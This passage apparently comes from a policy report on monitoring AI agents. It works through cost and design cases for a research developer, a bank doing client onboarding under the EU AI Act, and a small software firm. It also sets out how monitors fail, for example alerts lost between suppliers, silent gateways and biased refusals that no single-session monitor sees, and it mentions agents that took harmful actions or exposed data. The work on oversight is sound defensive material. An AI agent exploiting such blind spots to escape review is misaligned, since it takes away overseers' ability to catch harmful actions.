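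Suppose the developer spends $100 million a year on computing for research agents. Monitoring would cost $1 million at 1% of that spending and $20 million at 20%, the share OpenAI reportedly added to its development computing for monitoring. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an outside audit that checks logs and decisions would cost $1 million or more, so cost is a weak reason to skip one.

The developer should therefore keep the log, detector, rules and response in-house, and have its reviewers report to someone other than the head of research. Outside assessors should plant test cases, measure coverage and read a sample of the alerts the filters discarded. The developer would still control the assessors' access, so the agreement should let them publish any refusal of access, as Transluce's does.

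### A bank that uses another company's model to take on clients

Suppose a bank's agents verify applicants' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. If the agents assess the creditworthiness of individuals, the system is probably high-risk under the AI Act. If the bank builds the agents on a vendor's model and puts them into service under its own name, it appears to be a provider as well as a deployer, and would have to meet Articles 12 and 14 itself.

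Under Article 26, a bank meets the basic monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules already in EU financial law, and it keeps the agents' logs with its other regulatory records. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

For this bank, reviewing false alarms is likely to cost more than running the monitor. Suppose its agents handle 1,000 applicants a day at a computing cost of $1 each, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. A compliance officer who spends 15 minutes on each false alarm loses 2.5 hours a day, or $150 at $60 an hour. Running the monitor would cost $230 a day if it added 23% to the computing bill, and $10 if it added 1%. In the 1% case, halving the false alarms would save the bank $75 a day, while eliminating the monitor's running cost would save $10.

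The bank should own the log and buy the detector from a vendor that didn't make the agent. It should write the local rules itself and have its compliance staff review the alerts. The agent should be allowed to gather documents, but not to reject an applicant until a person has reviewed the case. Internal audit should send fictitious applications through the system and track each one to a decision.

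The detector will still miss an important harm if the agents turn down one group of applicants far more often than another, because each refusal can look defensible on its own. No monitor that reads one session at a time can detect this pattern, so the bank also needs someone to compare outcomes across thousands of applicants.

### A ten-person software firm with coding agents

A small software firm should use the monitor that comes with its agent. Such a firm has no security staff, and the AI Act's high-risk duties wouldn't normally cover its coding agents. It would also struggle to build anything as good. OpenAI reports that auto-review, the monitor that comes with Codex, rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful sessions on the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. This figure counts a rejection at any point in a session, possibly after some damage, and OpenAI warns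 customers not to treat auto-review as a guarantee of security.

The firm should therefore limit the damage an agent can do when the monitor misses a harmful action. It can keep the agents away from the live database, require a person to approve changes to the main copy of the code, and store backups where no agent can delete them. Most of this setup takes an afternoon. One engineer should also write the list of trusted servers, review blocked actions each week, and occasionally plant a harmful request on a test machine.

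That engineer's time is the main expense. Suppose the firm spends $24,000 a year on agents. A product like Watcher, which raises running costs by 3% to 5%, would add $720 to $1,200, plus any licence fee. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends two hours a week on monitoring, that time costs about $10,000 a year. A second monitor makes sense if the firm uses agents from several developers and wants one set of rules, but otherwise the firm would gain more from better backups.

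### Alerts that disappear between suppliers

The case for dividing the work has to allow for alerts that never reach the next supplier. Suppose one company's complete system catches 90% of harmful sessions. A deployer could instead choose a detector that catches 95%, but using it would add two handoffs, from the log to the detector and from the detector to the review desk. If each handoff passes on 97% of what it should, the share of harmful sessions that reaches a reviewer is

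0.95 × 0.97² ≈ 0.894

The better detector has made the system slightly worse. To come out ahead, each handoff would have to pass on more than 97.3%.

Handoffs of monitoring data usually work until someone changes a setting or a password expires, and then they may lose everything. A small, steady loss, such as 3%, is rare in practice. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes a handoff in which Tailscale's gateway collects the agents' logs and Apollo's Watcher analyses them. If such a gateway stopped sending the details of tool requests, the detector could keep running and find nothing wrong. OpenTelemetry notes that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

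A deployer can detect a complete monitor failure with little effort. Every hour, one program plants a harmful case in the log, and a separate program raises an alarm if the matching alert doesn't reach the review desk within ten minutes. A failure would then go unnoticed for at most 70 minutes, which is still long enough for serious harm. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A deployer should therefore set the agent to wait before taking its most dangerous actions whenever the monitor doesn't respond.

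The problem can still occur with a single supplier. OpenAI ran its own log and its own detector, and the monitor still skipped the condensed sessions for months. But OpenAI's staff could see both systems and fix the fault themselves. When the log and the detector come from different suppliers, each supplier can truthfully report that its own product is working.

Someone at the deployer has to be responsible for each alert from when it is logged until a decision is made. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that many serious failures come from confusion about roles and delegation, which ordinary system logs don't record. A deployer can record who received each alert, when they accepted it and what they decided. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also wants deployers to name a reviewer, define what triggers an intervention and set a route for escalation.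 It warns that an organisational chart is no substitute for these steps.

Connecting the parts of a monitoring system takes more work as the number of suppliers grows. A ten-person firm with one bundled monitor has little to connect. A bank with separate suppliers for its log, detector and night desk needs an engineer who tests the connections and has the authority to make each supplier fix problems on its side. If the bank can't spare an engineer, it should buy more of the parts from a single supplier, even if the detector is slightly weaker.
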